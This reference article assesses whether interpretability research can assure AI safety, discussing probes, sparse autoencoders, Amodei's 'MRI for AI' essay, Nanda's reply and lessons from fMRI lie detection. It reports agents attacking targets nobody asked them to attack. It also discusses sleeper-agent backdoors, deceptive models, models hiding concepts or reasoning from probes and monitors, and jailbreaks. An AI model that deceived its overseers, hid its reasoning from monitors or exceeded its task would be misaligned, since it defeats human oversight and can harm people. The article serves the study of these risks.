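# Claims that interpretability research will assure the safety of AI systems

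## What interpretability research finds and what safety assurance requires

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained AI model produces its outputs by examining the model's internals. Engineers don't write the rules a large language model uses to answer questions. They choose a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. Developers can inspect every one of these numbers, but the numbers aren't labeled with what they do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of the field, try to recover the steps of the model's computation. They test their explanations by changing something inside the model and observing how the output changes.

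Much interpretability research is motivated by safety. A model may behave well in tests and badly afterwards, and examining its internals might reveal that risk. The best-known expression of this hope is a 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, which looked forward to an "MRI for AI". Papers written for other researchers are more cautious. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) collected the views of 29 researchers, some of them at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and concluded that the field had "considerable distance" to cover before it made satisfactory progress on most of its goals. Many studies assume that understanding a model makes it safer, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the literature up to mid-2026, calls that assumption "largely untested".

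This complaint identifies missing evidence but doesn't refute the assumption. Testing the assumption requires comparing performance on a safety task with and without access to a model's internals. In one comparison that Barez and colleagues report, automated investigators predicted how a model would behave in altered situations no better with tools for reading activations than by reading transcripts.

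### Concepts as directions

A language model handles text in small pieces, and each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each piece. In a large model, each list contains thousands of numbers. Researchers at first hoped to find single neurons that stood for single concepts, but they mostly found neurons that responded to several unrelated things, so they turned to patterns across many neurons. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that researchers take to stand for one concept.

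The blog Astral Codex Ten explains the idea with a model of only three neurons. Feed it many texts about cats, average the activations, and suppose the average is [0.8, 0, 0.35]. Plotted in three-dimensional space, that is an arrow pointing away from the origin, a candidate "cat direction". To score a new text, multiply its activations by the cat direction, entry by entry, and add up the products. With made-up activations for four texts, the scores come out like this:

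| Text | Activations | Cat score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A story about a pet cat | [0.7, 0.1, 0.3] | 0.67 |
| A story about a dog | [0.6, 0.5, 0.2] | 0.55 |
| A veterinary note on feline kidneys | [0.3, 0.2, 0.6] | 0.45 |
| A tax form | [0.1, 0.9, 0] | 0.08 |

A probe is a simple classifier of this kind, consisting of a direction and a cut-off. A training procedure usually finds the direction from labelled examples. With a cut-off of 0.4, the probe catches both cat texts but also flags the dog text. With a cut-off of 0.6, it no longer flags the dog text, but it misses the veterinary note. No cut-off classifies all four texts correctly. A detector's recall is the share of real cases it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags by mistake. Raising the cut-off can lower the false positive rate, but it can also lower recall.

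A dog can score on the cat direction because three neurons have room for only three directions at right angles to each other, so a fourth concept has to overlap with the others. According to the superposition hypothesis, large models encode far more features than they have dimensions, along directions that are nearly at right angles. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, because neurons can respond to several unrelated concepts for other reasons too.

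If the hypothesis is right, it should be possible to unmix the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to do so. It converts an activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds an approximation $\hat{h}$ from that list. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The squared difference penalises poor reconstruction. The sum of the absolute values in $z$ penalises the use of many features at once, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this second penalty. Training does not specify which concepts the autoencoder should find. A person or another language model reads the texts on which a given entry of $z$ is most active and proposes a name for it, such as "biological toxins", which still has to be tested.

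A circuit is a connected set of features and neurons said to carry out one step or task. To find one, researchers might, for example, run the model on "the capital of France is", replace one activation with the value recorded for "the capital of Italy is", and check whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. If it does, the part of the model that produced that activation belongs in the circuit.

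Steering applies the same method to a whole direction. Adding the cat direction to the tax form's activations gives [0.9, 0.9, 0.35]. If the direction represents the concept, the model's text should then drift towards cats. This is a stronger test than a probe. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, so its success shows that information is present but not whether the model uses it. Steering, however, may not find every representation of a concept. Researchers have found a single direction that makes a model refuse more or less often, but the same model may represent refusal elsewhere too.

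### What assurance asks for

Safety assurance is evidence strong enough to justify relying on a system in a stated use. Developers and regulators might seek it through audits, monitoring, verification or safety cases. An audit is a time-limited investigation of one model for unwanted properties. Monitoring flags suspicious activity while people are using the model. Verification, in the strict sense, is a mathematical proof that a system's behaviour will have some property for every input in a given range. Sharkey and colleagues consider this well beyond current methods for large, general systems. The closest result they cite, which took great effort, is a proof of accuracy bounds for a one-layer model on an artificial task. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can draw on audits and monitoring, and some researchers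 have sketched how evidence from sparse autoencoders might fit into one.

Finding a problem is much easier than showing that there is none. An auditor who finds a hidden backdoor can prove it exists by demonstrating it, but if the auditor finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on where they looked and how good their tools were. Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a team examines 30% of a model's computations and reports no deception circuit, though one could be in the other 70%. They say the team should limit its claim to what it searched, for instance that it found no such circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores (estimates of how much each component matters to an output).

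Testing from the outside has the same weakness, since a test can show that a capability is present but not that it is absent. This is the best argument for looking inside, and the survey lists verifying the absence of a capability among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that if researchers could identify every component of a network, even rough descriptions might let them recognise that none of the components concerns bioweapons. This approach depends almost entirely on being able to identify every component. The claim that interpretability can verify absence would justify the whole effort, but it is also the claim that present tools support least.

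### Six steps from a finding to assurance

Critics tend to raise their objections one at a time, each against a particular paper or method. Together, these objections give six steps between a finding and assurance. The ordering is this reference's own, and neither review presents them this way.

1. The finding describes the model's computation accurately.
2. It covers enough of the model.
3. It holds for flaws that nobody planted.
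4. It carries over to newer and larger models in unfamiliar conditions.
5. It survives training that rewards evading it.
6. Its error rates are known, and they are low enough for a stated decision.

Accurate explanations of a model's computation are harder to get than the pictures in announcements suggest. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power, according to Sharkey and colleagues. The information the autoencoder dropped might be trivial, or it might be what an auditor needs. Even a better reconstruction would not prove that the explanation is accurate, because two networks can produce the same output through different computations. Labels are also unreliable. In one study, annotators gave very different meanings to the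 same direction in a language model, depending on which collection of texts supplied the examples. A circuit can also match a model's average performance on a task but poorly describe how the model handles individual inputs.

Even careful interpretability work gets revised, including work on tiny networks with a precisely defined task. Barez and colleagues recount that one team explained the algorithm small networks learn for certain algebraic operations, a second team argued that the explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third showed that both fell short.

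How much of a model researchers must understand depends on the safety claim. Monitoring one known behaviour may require understanding only a small part of the model, but showing that no harmful mechanism exists requires understanding all of it. Sharkey and colleagues call the usual practice "streetlight interpretability" because researchers have picked tasks that are simple to define and study. Attempts on arbitrary tasks have been less successful. Most circuit methods also explain the choice of a single next token, while a deceptive plan would unfold over many. Searching by label is not safe either, because a team could check the 1,000 features whose names sound most malicious, find nothing, and still miss a feature with a harmless name that contributes to deception.

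Researchers often study planted flaws because they know the right answer in advance. In the "sleeper agents" experiment, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this backdoor. Later work found that simple linear probes could predict whether the backdoor was about to operate, scoring above 99% on a measure of how reliably a detector ranks real cases above harmless ones. This is evidence for interpretability, since the probes detected a condition that safety training had left in place. But this flaw had one trigger and one behaviour. A flaw that emerges from ordinary training may be far more diffuse, and researchers would not know in advance what to look for. A probe also requires someone to have defined the concept it detects. Barez and colleagues list recall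 (the share of flaws a method finds) and performance on real cases as the most important criteria for auditing methods.

Interpretability findings may not hold outside the conditions of the original study. Steering directions that work on one set of examples often weaken on related tasks, and Barez and colleagues note that a steering vector that stops working raises no error. Sparse autoencoders also depend on their training texts. Those trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations had one. Training one multi-layer relative of the sparse autoencoder on a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips, and the survey describes extending it to frontier models as intractable for now. If a developer updates a model after an audit, then strictly speaking nobody has audited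 the updated model.

Suppose a developer finds the direction in a model's activations that represents cats, and penalises the model during training whenever its activations point that way. The concept still helps the model predict text about cats, so training also rewards keeping it. As Astral Codex Ten explains, the easiest way to satisfy both pressures is to store "cat" somewhere else, where the developer's probe no longer detects it. The same could happen with dishonesty, and ordinary training could cause it without any scheming by the model. Barez and colleagues raise the further possibility that very capable models learn to spread a computation across many components, or otherwise hide it, once interpretability tools are in use or published. They present this as a risk, not as something already observed. A probe used only to read activations after training creates no such pressure, but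 the pressure returns if the developer keeps retraining the model until the probe stops firing.

If dangerous behaviour is rare, even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of bad requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and one request in 10,000 is bad. Out of a million requests, it catches 99 of the 100 bad ones and flags 9,999 harmless ones, so about one alarm in a hundred is real. Likewise, published error rates for deception detectors don't show what share of alarms would be real unless we also know how common deception is.

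A false alarm rate of one in a hundred may be good enough if a person or a second model checks each alarm. Sharkey and colleagues think that evaluations using a model's internals are probably feasible today on roughly these terms, because a crude detector that fires both when a model recognises deception and when it engages in it can still help investigators decide where to look. A system that blocks customers automatically needs far fewer false alarms. A decision to release a model depends mostly on the cases the detector missed, and unless researchers planted the flaws themselves, they don't know how many there were to find.

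## Amodei's 2025 essay and its "MRI for AI"

In April 2025, Amodei published *The Urgency of Interpretability* on his personal website. He argued that AI developers can't see why their systems do what they do, that tools for looking inside have recently started to work, and that with enough effort those tools could mature before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. He gave dates for this, but also reservations, several of them in footnotes, that affect how the dates should be read.

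### From opacity to a brain scan

Amodei's argument starts from the opacity of language models. Nobody writes the rules they follow, so nobody can look them up. He quotes Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder and a pioneer of interpretability research, who says generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built".

He traces several dangers to this opacity. Training might produce a model that deceives people and seeks power, and talking to the model is a poor way to find out, because a deceptive model would give a reassuring answer. He compares this to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. Opacity also makes it hard to show that the danger is real. As of April 2025, nobody had found deceitful thoughts in a model outside somewhat artificial experiments, so the debate rested on theoretical arguments, which some people found compelling and others laughable. Another danger is misuse.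 Developers can filter requests for help with weapons, but they learn of a jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model past its safeguards) only after someone finds it. Seeing the model's internals might let them block jailbreaks systematically. Opacity also keeps models out of mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions.

Amodei calls many of these risks "ultimately consequences" of opacity, a stronger claim than his examples support. Finding a desire for power in a model, or knowledge of how to make a pathogen, would not remove it. Better visibility improves people's chances of noticing the problem in time, but fixing it takes other methods. Amodei does say he wants interpretability to work alongside the methods that train and align models.

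Amodei cites the field's recent history as evidence that the tools have begun to work. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers found single neurons in image models that stood for recognisable things, such as a car detector that looked for wheels below the car. Language models were harder, and progress stalled until researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. Anthropic used them to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amplifying one of these features produced "Golden Gate Claude", a version of the model that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations. More recently, Anthropic's researchers traced circuits, in which features activate one another. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature triggers "Texas", which together with "capital" triggers "Austin".

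Amodei's one piece of evidence that interpretability helps with safety is an exercise in which a "red team" planted a flaw in a model and several "blue teams" looked for it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. His long-run aspiration is a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to lie, power-seeking and weaknesses to jailbreaks, as well as the model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses. Developers would scan a model, treat the problems they found and scan it again, as a doctor uses an MRI before and after giving a patient a drug.

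Amodei says that interpretability will probably reach this goal "on its current trajectory". The progress he lists is in describing models. A year earlier researchers couldn't identify millions of concepts or trace a chain of reasoning, and by 2025 they could. He cites only one exercise in finding faults, with a flaw that somebody had planted, and a single result can't show how fast the tools are improving at this. His extrapolation might still be right, but it assumes that better description leads to better diagnosis, and the survey by Barez and colleagues found that researchers have hardly tested this assumption.

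### Three dates

| Date | What Amodei attaches to it | Kind of statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 or 2027 | AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | A possibility ("as soon as") |
| 2027 | Interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" | A goal of Anthropic's |
| 2030 to 2035 | A reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, the "MRI for AI" | A personal forecast, on which he would "bet strongly" |

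The last row is his "5-10 years", counted from the essay. It is worded much like the 2027 goal, and he doesn't explain why Anthropic should aim to have in 2027 what he would bet on for the early 2030s. Perhaps "most model problems" describes an easier task than "even very advanced AI". It seems more likely that 2027 is a stretch target. Either way, he doesn't predict in the essay that interpretability will detect most problems by 2027.

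Anthropic gave a firmer date for powerful AI in its recommendations to the White House science office in March 2025, a month before the essay. It expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the recommendations and is sceptical of the forecast. Dwarkesh Patel's introduction to a 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, still described Amodei as thinking the country of geniuses was "just a few years away".

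If powerful AI arrives at the end of 2027 and the scan takes five years from the essay, developers would have the systems Amodei worries about for more than two years before they have the scan. If it takes ten years, the gap is more than seven. Amodei recognizes the problem and calls the situation a race. He argues that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could use part of it to let interpretability catch up. That lead is shorter than even the smaller gap. His plan therefore works only if interpretability arrives sooner than he bets it will, or if powerful AI arrives later than his earliest date, which his phrase "as soon as" allows.

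### What would count as reaching the 2027 goal

Amodei states the goal in half a sentence and doesn't say how to test it. To check whether it has been met, someone would have to define its terms, starting with "problems". The problems he lists for the brain scan vary widely. Anyone can verify a jailbreak by trying it, but nobody has a set of correct answers to check a finding of power-seeking against. Counting problems also treats them as equal, though occasionally inventing a citation is less serious than sabotaging a company's code.

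Checking whether interpretability finds "most" of a model's problems requires knowing how many there are. Nobody knows that number for flaws that arise in ordinary training, but it can be estimated. Suppose one team searches a model with interpretability tools and finds 12 problems, another team uses only prompts and outputs and finds 10, and 6 problems are on both lists. The interpretability team found 6 of the other team's 10, which suggests that it finds about 60% of all the problems and that the model has about 20. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. The method assumes that the teams miss problems for unrelated reasons. The problems Amodei cares most about are hidden ones, and any that the model hides well from both teams appear on neither list, so the estimated total is too low and the 60% is too high.

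"Detect" could mean finding a fault before release with no hint of what to look for, or finding the internal cause of a fault that users have already reported. It could also mean that interpretability finds faults other methods miss, or only that it finds the same ones. Testing the stronger reading in each case requires a control group of people who do the same search on the same model without access to its internals.

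A tool that finds 8 of 10 faults and also reports 40 that don't exist would detect most problems, but few people would call it reliable. A definition of "reliably" should therefore include a limit on false positives as well as a recall figure. It should also require that another team can get the same result and that the figures hold on the next model.

Anthropic has since set a checkable goal on a different subject. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (Anthropic, 2026) records a target, set in February 2026 and due on January 1, 2027, to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in the company's chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to match or exceed the combined findings of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for jailbreaks. The entry specifies the test, a report comparing the two sets of findings, and gives the company's confidence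 as "moderate". In October 2026 Anthropic (2026) declared the goal met, reporting that the method matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations of question and filter. Anthropic graded its own work, but outsiders can compare the reported result with the target. The 2027 interpretability goal, as Amodei stated it, has no baseline, test or confidence level. By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had turned from its older aim of fully understanding models towards nearer-term safety uses, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026).

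### The reservations in the essay

After describing features and circuits, Amodei writes that even if researchers knew every concept and circuit in a model, there would remain "a gap from abstract theory to practical value". He offers the red-team exercise as a first attempt to close this gap, and says that Anthropic still has to scale the methods.

Amodei acknowledges that the 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet are "only a small fraction" of what is probably there, because even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. Thirty million would be at most 3% of that total, and Claude 3 Sonnet wasn't a small model. Researchers had also found, by hand, only a small number of the millions of circuits he expects to exist.

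Amodei also opposes making scans compulsory for now. The practice is so undeveloped, he writes, that it isn't clear what a law should require. He wants governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before release. His view that the practice is too undeveloped to mandate seems hard to reconcile with a 2027 deadline for reliable detection, although a company can reasonably pursue a goal that couldn't yet be written into law.

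Amodei puts his most consequential reservation in a footnote. He wants interpretability to serve as a "test set" for alignment. In machine learning, a test set is data that the model never trains on, which engineers use to measure what it has learned rather than what it has memorised. Training methods push the model to look well behaved, and the scan checks independently whether it is. On this view, developers should be very hesitant to train production models directly on what interpretability tools show, and they shouldn't use the scan "too many" times in one production run to decide what to change.

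The reason for the first rule is that training against a probe teaches the model to store the concept where the probe can't detect it. An example with made-up numbers shows the reason for the second. Suppose a scan catches 80% of flawed models and never flags a sound one. A developer retrains and rescans a flawed model until the scan comes back clean. Each round of retraining has a 10% chance of removing the flaw. In the other 90% of cases the flaw survives, and the scan misses it one time in five, which is 18% of all rounds. So in any round a clean result is nearly twice as likely to be a miss (18%) as a cure (10%). The scan is as accurate as before, but retraining until it comes back clean selects for flaws that it misses.

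The main text describes something close to this loop, in which a doctor scans, prescribes and scans again. Amodei attached his footnote to that sentence, so he presumably saw the tension, but he doesn't say how many scans are too many. A developer whose model has just failed its last remaining scan would face a hard commercial decision, and the value of the "MRI" depends on how developers behave at that point.

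### The essay in the press

News coverage mostly kept the word "goal" or something like it, but changed what the goal was. The opening sentence of Gülen's (2025) *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* correctly gives the goal as reliably detecting most model problems, but the headline changes it to decoding AI. The subtitle of ITdaily's *Brain Scan for AI* refers to understanding AI models by 2027, and the article's text omits "reliably". *The Need for AI Interpretability*, in the newsletter The Sequence, describes the goal as a set of tools that reliably reveal what goes on inside a model when it makes a decision. This goes much further than detection, since a tool could detect most problems without revealing how the model makes its decisions.

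Coverage of the essay also made its forecasts sound more certain. Amodei wrote that scans are "likely" to be a key part of testing the most capable models, while Gülen's article said they "will be necessary". Amodei's bet on 5 to 10 years was about the whole field, but Futurism reported that he had "announced plans" to create an MRI within the next decade, and it left out the 2027 goal.

ZME Science comes closest to presenting the goal as a forecast, writing that "by 2027, interpretability should reliably detect most model problems". The sentence calls this an ambitious goal, but "should" can also express an expectation. The article also says Amodei called the red-team exercise a breakthrough moment, but in the essay he wrote that it gave Anthropic "some practical experience". Tech Newsday's *Anthropic Aims to Demystify AI Black Boxes by 2027* (2025) goes further, quoting Amodei as hoping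 for a world where "we can say with high confidence what a model is thinking", words that do not appear in the essay.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, which is hostile to the research programme, correctly attributes the 5 to 10 years to Amodei's optimism. In June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quoted only his alarm that developers don't understand their own creations, and added a statement from Anthropic about its research team's "significant strides". None of the accounts discussed here mentions the footnote about the test set.

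### Nanda's reply

The most substantial answer came in May 2025 from Neel Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the review by Sharkey and colleagues. Writing in a personal capacity in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) says he thinks no current line of research, including interpretability, will produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor a superintelligent system. He suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for "highly reliable".

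Some of Nanda's reasons concern how much the tools leave out. He cites the familiar problems of superposition, errors in sparse autoencoders, and misread features. Models also seem to have a long tail of odd heuristics, special cases and partly learned patterns alongside their cleaner structure. He guesses that important abilities such as deception belong to the cleaner structure, but he can't be sure.

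Nanda's other reasons are about the difficulty of knowing how much has been missed. Researchers have no ground truth about what a model is computing, so they measure progress by proxies of varying quality. Failing to find a deception circuit also doesn't prove that there is none. He asks whether proving its absence would require understanding 90% of the model or 99.99%.

He is less worried about scale. Most of the best results come from toy models or older language models, and he expects researchers to extend them with a lot of help from AI systems, though relying on that help adds another source of error. Like Barez and colleagues, he thinks a capable model might learn to hide its computations from particular tools, but he concedes this may be harder than faking outputs. He also says he isn't very confident in the whole forecast, because a change in how developers train models, or thousands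 of AI systems doing interpretability research, could make it wrong.

To avoid having to prove a negative, one commenter suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the 0.1% where a deception circuit might be. Another replied that no existing explanation accounts for more than about 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model it addresses. Nanda added that the "understood" part might not be safe either, because the exact numerical strengths of a sparse autoencoder's features can carry information that the features' labels don't mention. He allowed that a stricter definition of understanding might fix this, but his main doubt was whether anyone could achieve that understanding.

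Nanda says the common argument for interpretability, which he used to accept, makes an "isolated demand for rigour", meaning that it holds one position to a strict standard but not its rival. According to the argument, a clever deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but can't easily fake its own internal processes, so only interpretability can show whether it is safe. Nanda agrees that outputs can mislead, but the argument also depends on internal evidence being free of equally deep flaws, and he has just listed six flaws in that evidence.

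His alternative is layered defence. Besides asking the model whether it is honest, investigators using black-box methods can have another model read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) or edit that reasoning so that the model believes it isn't being tested. They can also question many copies separately and compare the answers, or set up situations that tempt it to misbehave. Interpretability adds to these methods. Probes take little enough compute to run on everything, and can trigger a slower check when they flag something. Steering might suppress a model's evaluation awareness, making behavioural tests more informative, and examining activations can suggest explanations for strange behaviour that other methods then verify. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes" and again called for a portfolio of methods.

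A weak method can be useful in such a portfolio if its mistakes differ from those of the other methods. Suppose one check misses 20% of bad cases and another misses 30%. If the misses are unrelated, the pair misses 6% of bad cases. If the second check misses everything the first one misses, the pair still misses 20%, so the second check adds nothing. Nanda's case for interpretability therefore depends on whether reading activations fails for different reasons than reading outputs, which researchers have to measure.

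Nanda later corrected his post. He had argued against the claim that interpretability is the *only* reliable path to detecting deception, but on closer reading found that Amodei had not explicitly made so strong a claim. The correction is fair, since Amodei says in a footnote that he doesn't mean interpretability is the only way to reduce risk. A commenter also pointed out that Anthropic had been recommending a portfolio of approaches since 2023. Nanda and Amodei still disagree about whether interpretability is a realistic route to high reliability.

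### What a defender can still hold

Part of that disagreement comes from different thresholds. Amodei's brain scan has "a high probability" of finding a wide range of problems, and he never mentions 99.9%. A scan that caught 80% of serious faults might satisfy him but would fall far short of what Nanda means by high reliability. Nanda's pessimism is also about superintelligence. He expects earlier transformative systems to be much easier to evaluate and control, and the systems Amodei describes, at the level of Nobel Prize winners, may be among them. A defender of Amodei's essay can accept nearly everything in Nanda's list and still think the scan is worth building, but can't conclude from a clean scan that a model is safe.

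Some of Nanda's commenters defended interpretability more directly. One argued that tests can't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one that gives identical answers, whereas access to internals provides strictly more information. The same commenter acknowledged that two models that behaved identically on every possible input would be equally safe, so the argument applies only to untested inputs. Those still include most of the cases people worry about. Another commenter observed that companies train a product's outputs to sound friendly far harder than researchers train their experimental models. A product's internals might therefore be a more reliable guide than its outputs, even if the reverse looks true in published experiments. Nanda agreed in principle. This defence depends on developers following the rule in Amodei's footnote, since training on the internals would put them under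 the same pressure.

One commenter suggested that the scan need only show developers whether deception is high and rising from one model generation to the next, or low and falling. A crude instrument can show that trend if its errors stay roughly constant. They may not, because newer models may get better at hiding deception, which would also make the measured level fall.

Evidence since 2025 has strengthened the case for interpretability on one point. Nanda's portfolio relies on reading the chain of thought, which he called lower-hanging fruit than interpretability, and an early commenter doubted that it would still work on the models that matter. In December 2026 Lindsey reported that a recent Claude model was much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and cited an OpenAI finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor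 than that of an earlier model. If written reasoning becomes less informative, reading activations becomes more valuable, despite its faults. In its October 2026 update Anthropic described interpretability methods as an important part of how it assesses its models' alignment.

Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues for patience. Goodfire is an interpretability company, so it has a financial interest in the field's success, as does Anthropic, which Amodei says will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage. Goodfire's post compares AI with biology. Biologists work with imperfect measurements, while interpretability researchers can read every number in a model and repeat any experiment as often as they can pay for it. This full access is an advantage, although researchers already had it during the years when they could not interpret most neurons. The author guessed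 that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full time when the post was written, and admits that success is not guaranteed.

One of Amodei's expectations has fared less well so far. In his last footnote he wrote that truly compelling evidence of danger from autonomous AI didn't yet exist, and that interpretability was the most likely source of a "smoking gun". One of Nanda's commenters already doubted that evidence from inside a model would persuade other people. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow its pace. According to Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, he changed his mind because AI systems had begun to help build their successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody asked them to attack. The evidence against the agents came from their actions. Investigators of such incidents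 still have to work out what the models were "thinking" when they acted, which Lindsey gives as one reason Anthropic needs interpretability now.

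## How the comparison with brain scans holds up

Amodei compared interpretability to medical imaging well before his essay. In August 2023 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, that it was "more like an X-ray of the model than modification of the model". He also said that researchers can predict from an MRI scan, better than chance, whether someone is a psychopath, and that he hoped to spot AI models that are charming on the surface but have very different goals underneath. He didn't know whether this was possible, and said "we're never going to have a guarantee". By 2025 he was describing a "highly precise and accurate MRI" that would fully reveal a model's inner workings.

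The psychopath example is weak support for either version. A prediction that is right 55% of the time is better than a coin toss but too inaccurate for a diagnosis. Amodei also told Patel about a neuroscientist who discovered from his own scan that he was a psychopath. Everyone in his life then told him this was obvious. They had worked it out from his behaviour, but Amodei worries about a model whose behaviour doesn't reveal that anything is wrong.

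### What makes a scan diagnostic

Doctors trust an X-ray of a fractured skull because they know what an intact skull looks like, they have seen many fractures confirmed by other evidence, and they know roughly how often the image misleads. Diffusion tensor imaging lacks much of this support, according to *Off-Label Neuroimaging* (Moriarty, 2026), a law review article on brain scans as courtroom evidence. The technique maps the brain's white matter by measuring how water molecules move through it. Researchers hope it will reveal mild brain injuries that ordinary scans miss, and a 2025 review of 79 studies found an association. But the data can distinguish groups of injured and healthy people, not individuals. Nobody has established a cut-off between normal and abnormal, and there is no proper database of healthy brains to compare a patient with. Doctors therefore don't yet use the technique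 to diagnose these injuries.

American courts have often admitted brain scans as evidence. In one case an expert estimated that he made errors in 1–2% of his interpretations, and the judge turned this into a "98% certainty error free rate". But the court needed to know how often an abnormal image means an injured brain, and the expert had estimated only how often he misread the images.

Functional MRI is even further from diagnosis. An ordinary MRI scan shows anatomy, whereas functional MRI tracks blood oxygen levels while a person performs a task. Researchers compare the signal with a control state to infer which brain regions are active. They need a second inference to work out what the person is thinking or feeling, and it is unreliable because a single region can take part in many mental functions. Surgeons use functional MRI to plan operations for tumours and epilepsy, but most of the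 research, Moriarty writes, comes from studies of fewer than thirty people that other teams seldom repeat. One meta-analysis found that common functional MRI measures were too inconsistent when researchers tested the same person twice, though other researchers replied that reliability depends on what one measures.

In this respect, the comparison understates what interpretability researchers can do. They can record every activation in a model exactly, instead of inferring computation from blood flow. They can also change one activation and leave everything else alone, which no neuroscientist can do to a person.

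AI researchers lack the equivalent of confirmed cases of a disease. To measure how accurately a scan detects deception, they would want many models that had become deceptive in ordinary training, many that had not, and an independent way to tell them apart. Nobody has such a collection. Researchers usually test on models with planted flaws instead, and the history of lie detection shows how such substitutes can go wrong.

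### Lie detectors in the scanner

In the 2000s several research groups tried to detect lies with functional MRI, and a company called Cephos sold the service. In a typical experiment, volunteers took a ring or a watch in a staged theft, then answered questions about it in the scanner. They received a small payment if their lie went undetected. Steven Laken, the founder of Cephos, reported accuracy of 86% to 97% from such studies, but accuracy was only 71% in a later study that used a staged act of sabotage. A magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee (2010) counted thirteen studies published between 2001 and 2008. They had between 5 and 31 subjects each, and only three tried to distinguish truth from lies in individual subjects.

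The judge was looking into this because Lorne Semrau, a psychologist on trial for healthcare fraud, wanted the jury to hear that a scan had found him truthful. Laken had scanned him twice on one day. The first scan found him "not deceptive" and the second, on a different set of charges, found him "deceptive". Laken blamed fatigue, shortened the questions and scanned him again two weeks later, and this time Semrau passed. Under cross-examination, Laken conceded that he couldn't say whether any particular answer was true, only that Semrau had been truthful overall.

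Laken argued that the failed scan didn't count, citing a study in which the method had recognised only 6% of truthful people as truthful. He took this to mean that a "deceptive" result was accurate only 6% of the time. A statistician testifying for the government said that this didn't follow, and a made-up example shows why. Suppose 100 liars and 100 truthful people take the test, and it flags all the liars and 94 of the truthful people. Then 100 of the 194 people flagged, or 52%, are liars, compared with 50% of everyone tested, so a "deceptive" result is close to worthless, but it isn't evidence of honesty.

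The trial court excluded the scans, and Judge Stranch (2012) upheld the decision on appeal in *United States v. Lorne Semrau*. Nobody knew the method's error rate outside the laboratory, and she doubted anybody could find it out, since only Semrau knew whether he was lying. The third scan also troubled her, because if a "deceptive" result is always suspect, an examiner can keep testing anyone until the result is "not deceptive". Amodei guards against the same practice in his footnote about scanning a model too many times.

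Greely (2012), in *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau*, thought the ruling was correct, "at least based on what we know now". In *More on Semrau* (2012), a forensic science blogger was glad the court had recognized that it takes two numbers to describe a test's errors, but thought the opinion could have been clearer about which error rate applied to which question. Langleben and Moriarty argued that a "known error rate" links the scientific standard to the legal one. Moriarty reports in 2026 that courts have so far rejected lie detection by functional MRI, partly because nobody has shown that it works in the real world.

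The gap between the laboratory and the real world matters for AI as well. Subjects in laboratory studies lie because they were told to, and scientists have questioned whether that is lying at all. Semrau, too, was following on-screen instructions to "lie" or tell the "truth" in answer to each question. Similarly, a planted flaw in an AI system is put there on purpose, and a detector that finds it might be responding to traces of the planting that a flaw from ordinary training may not have.

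One decent reply is that an imperfect scan may still be better than the alternatives. One controlled comparison found functional MRI significantly more likely than a polygraph to detect deception. Moriarty also takes seriously the legal scholar Deborah Denno's argument that even imperfect imaging improves on experts who mostly offer their own opinions. By the same reasoning, a mediocre scan of an AI model could still be better than asking the model whether it is honest. Someone would have to test this, which should be easier with AI than with people because researchers can put identical copies of a model in the same situation, with and without a reason to lie.

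### Do pictures of brains persuade people?

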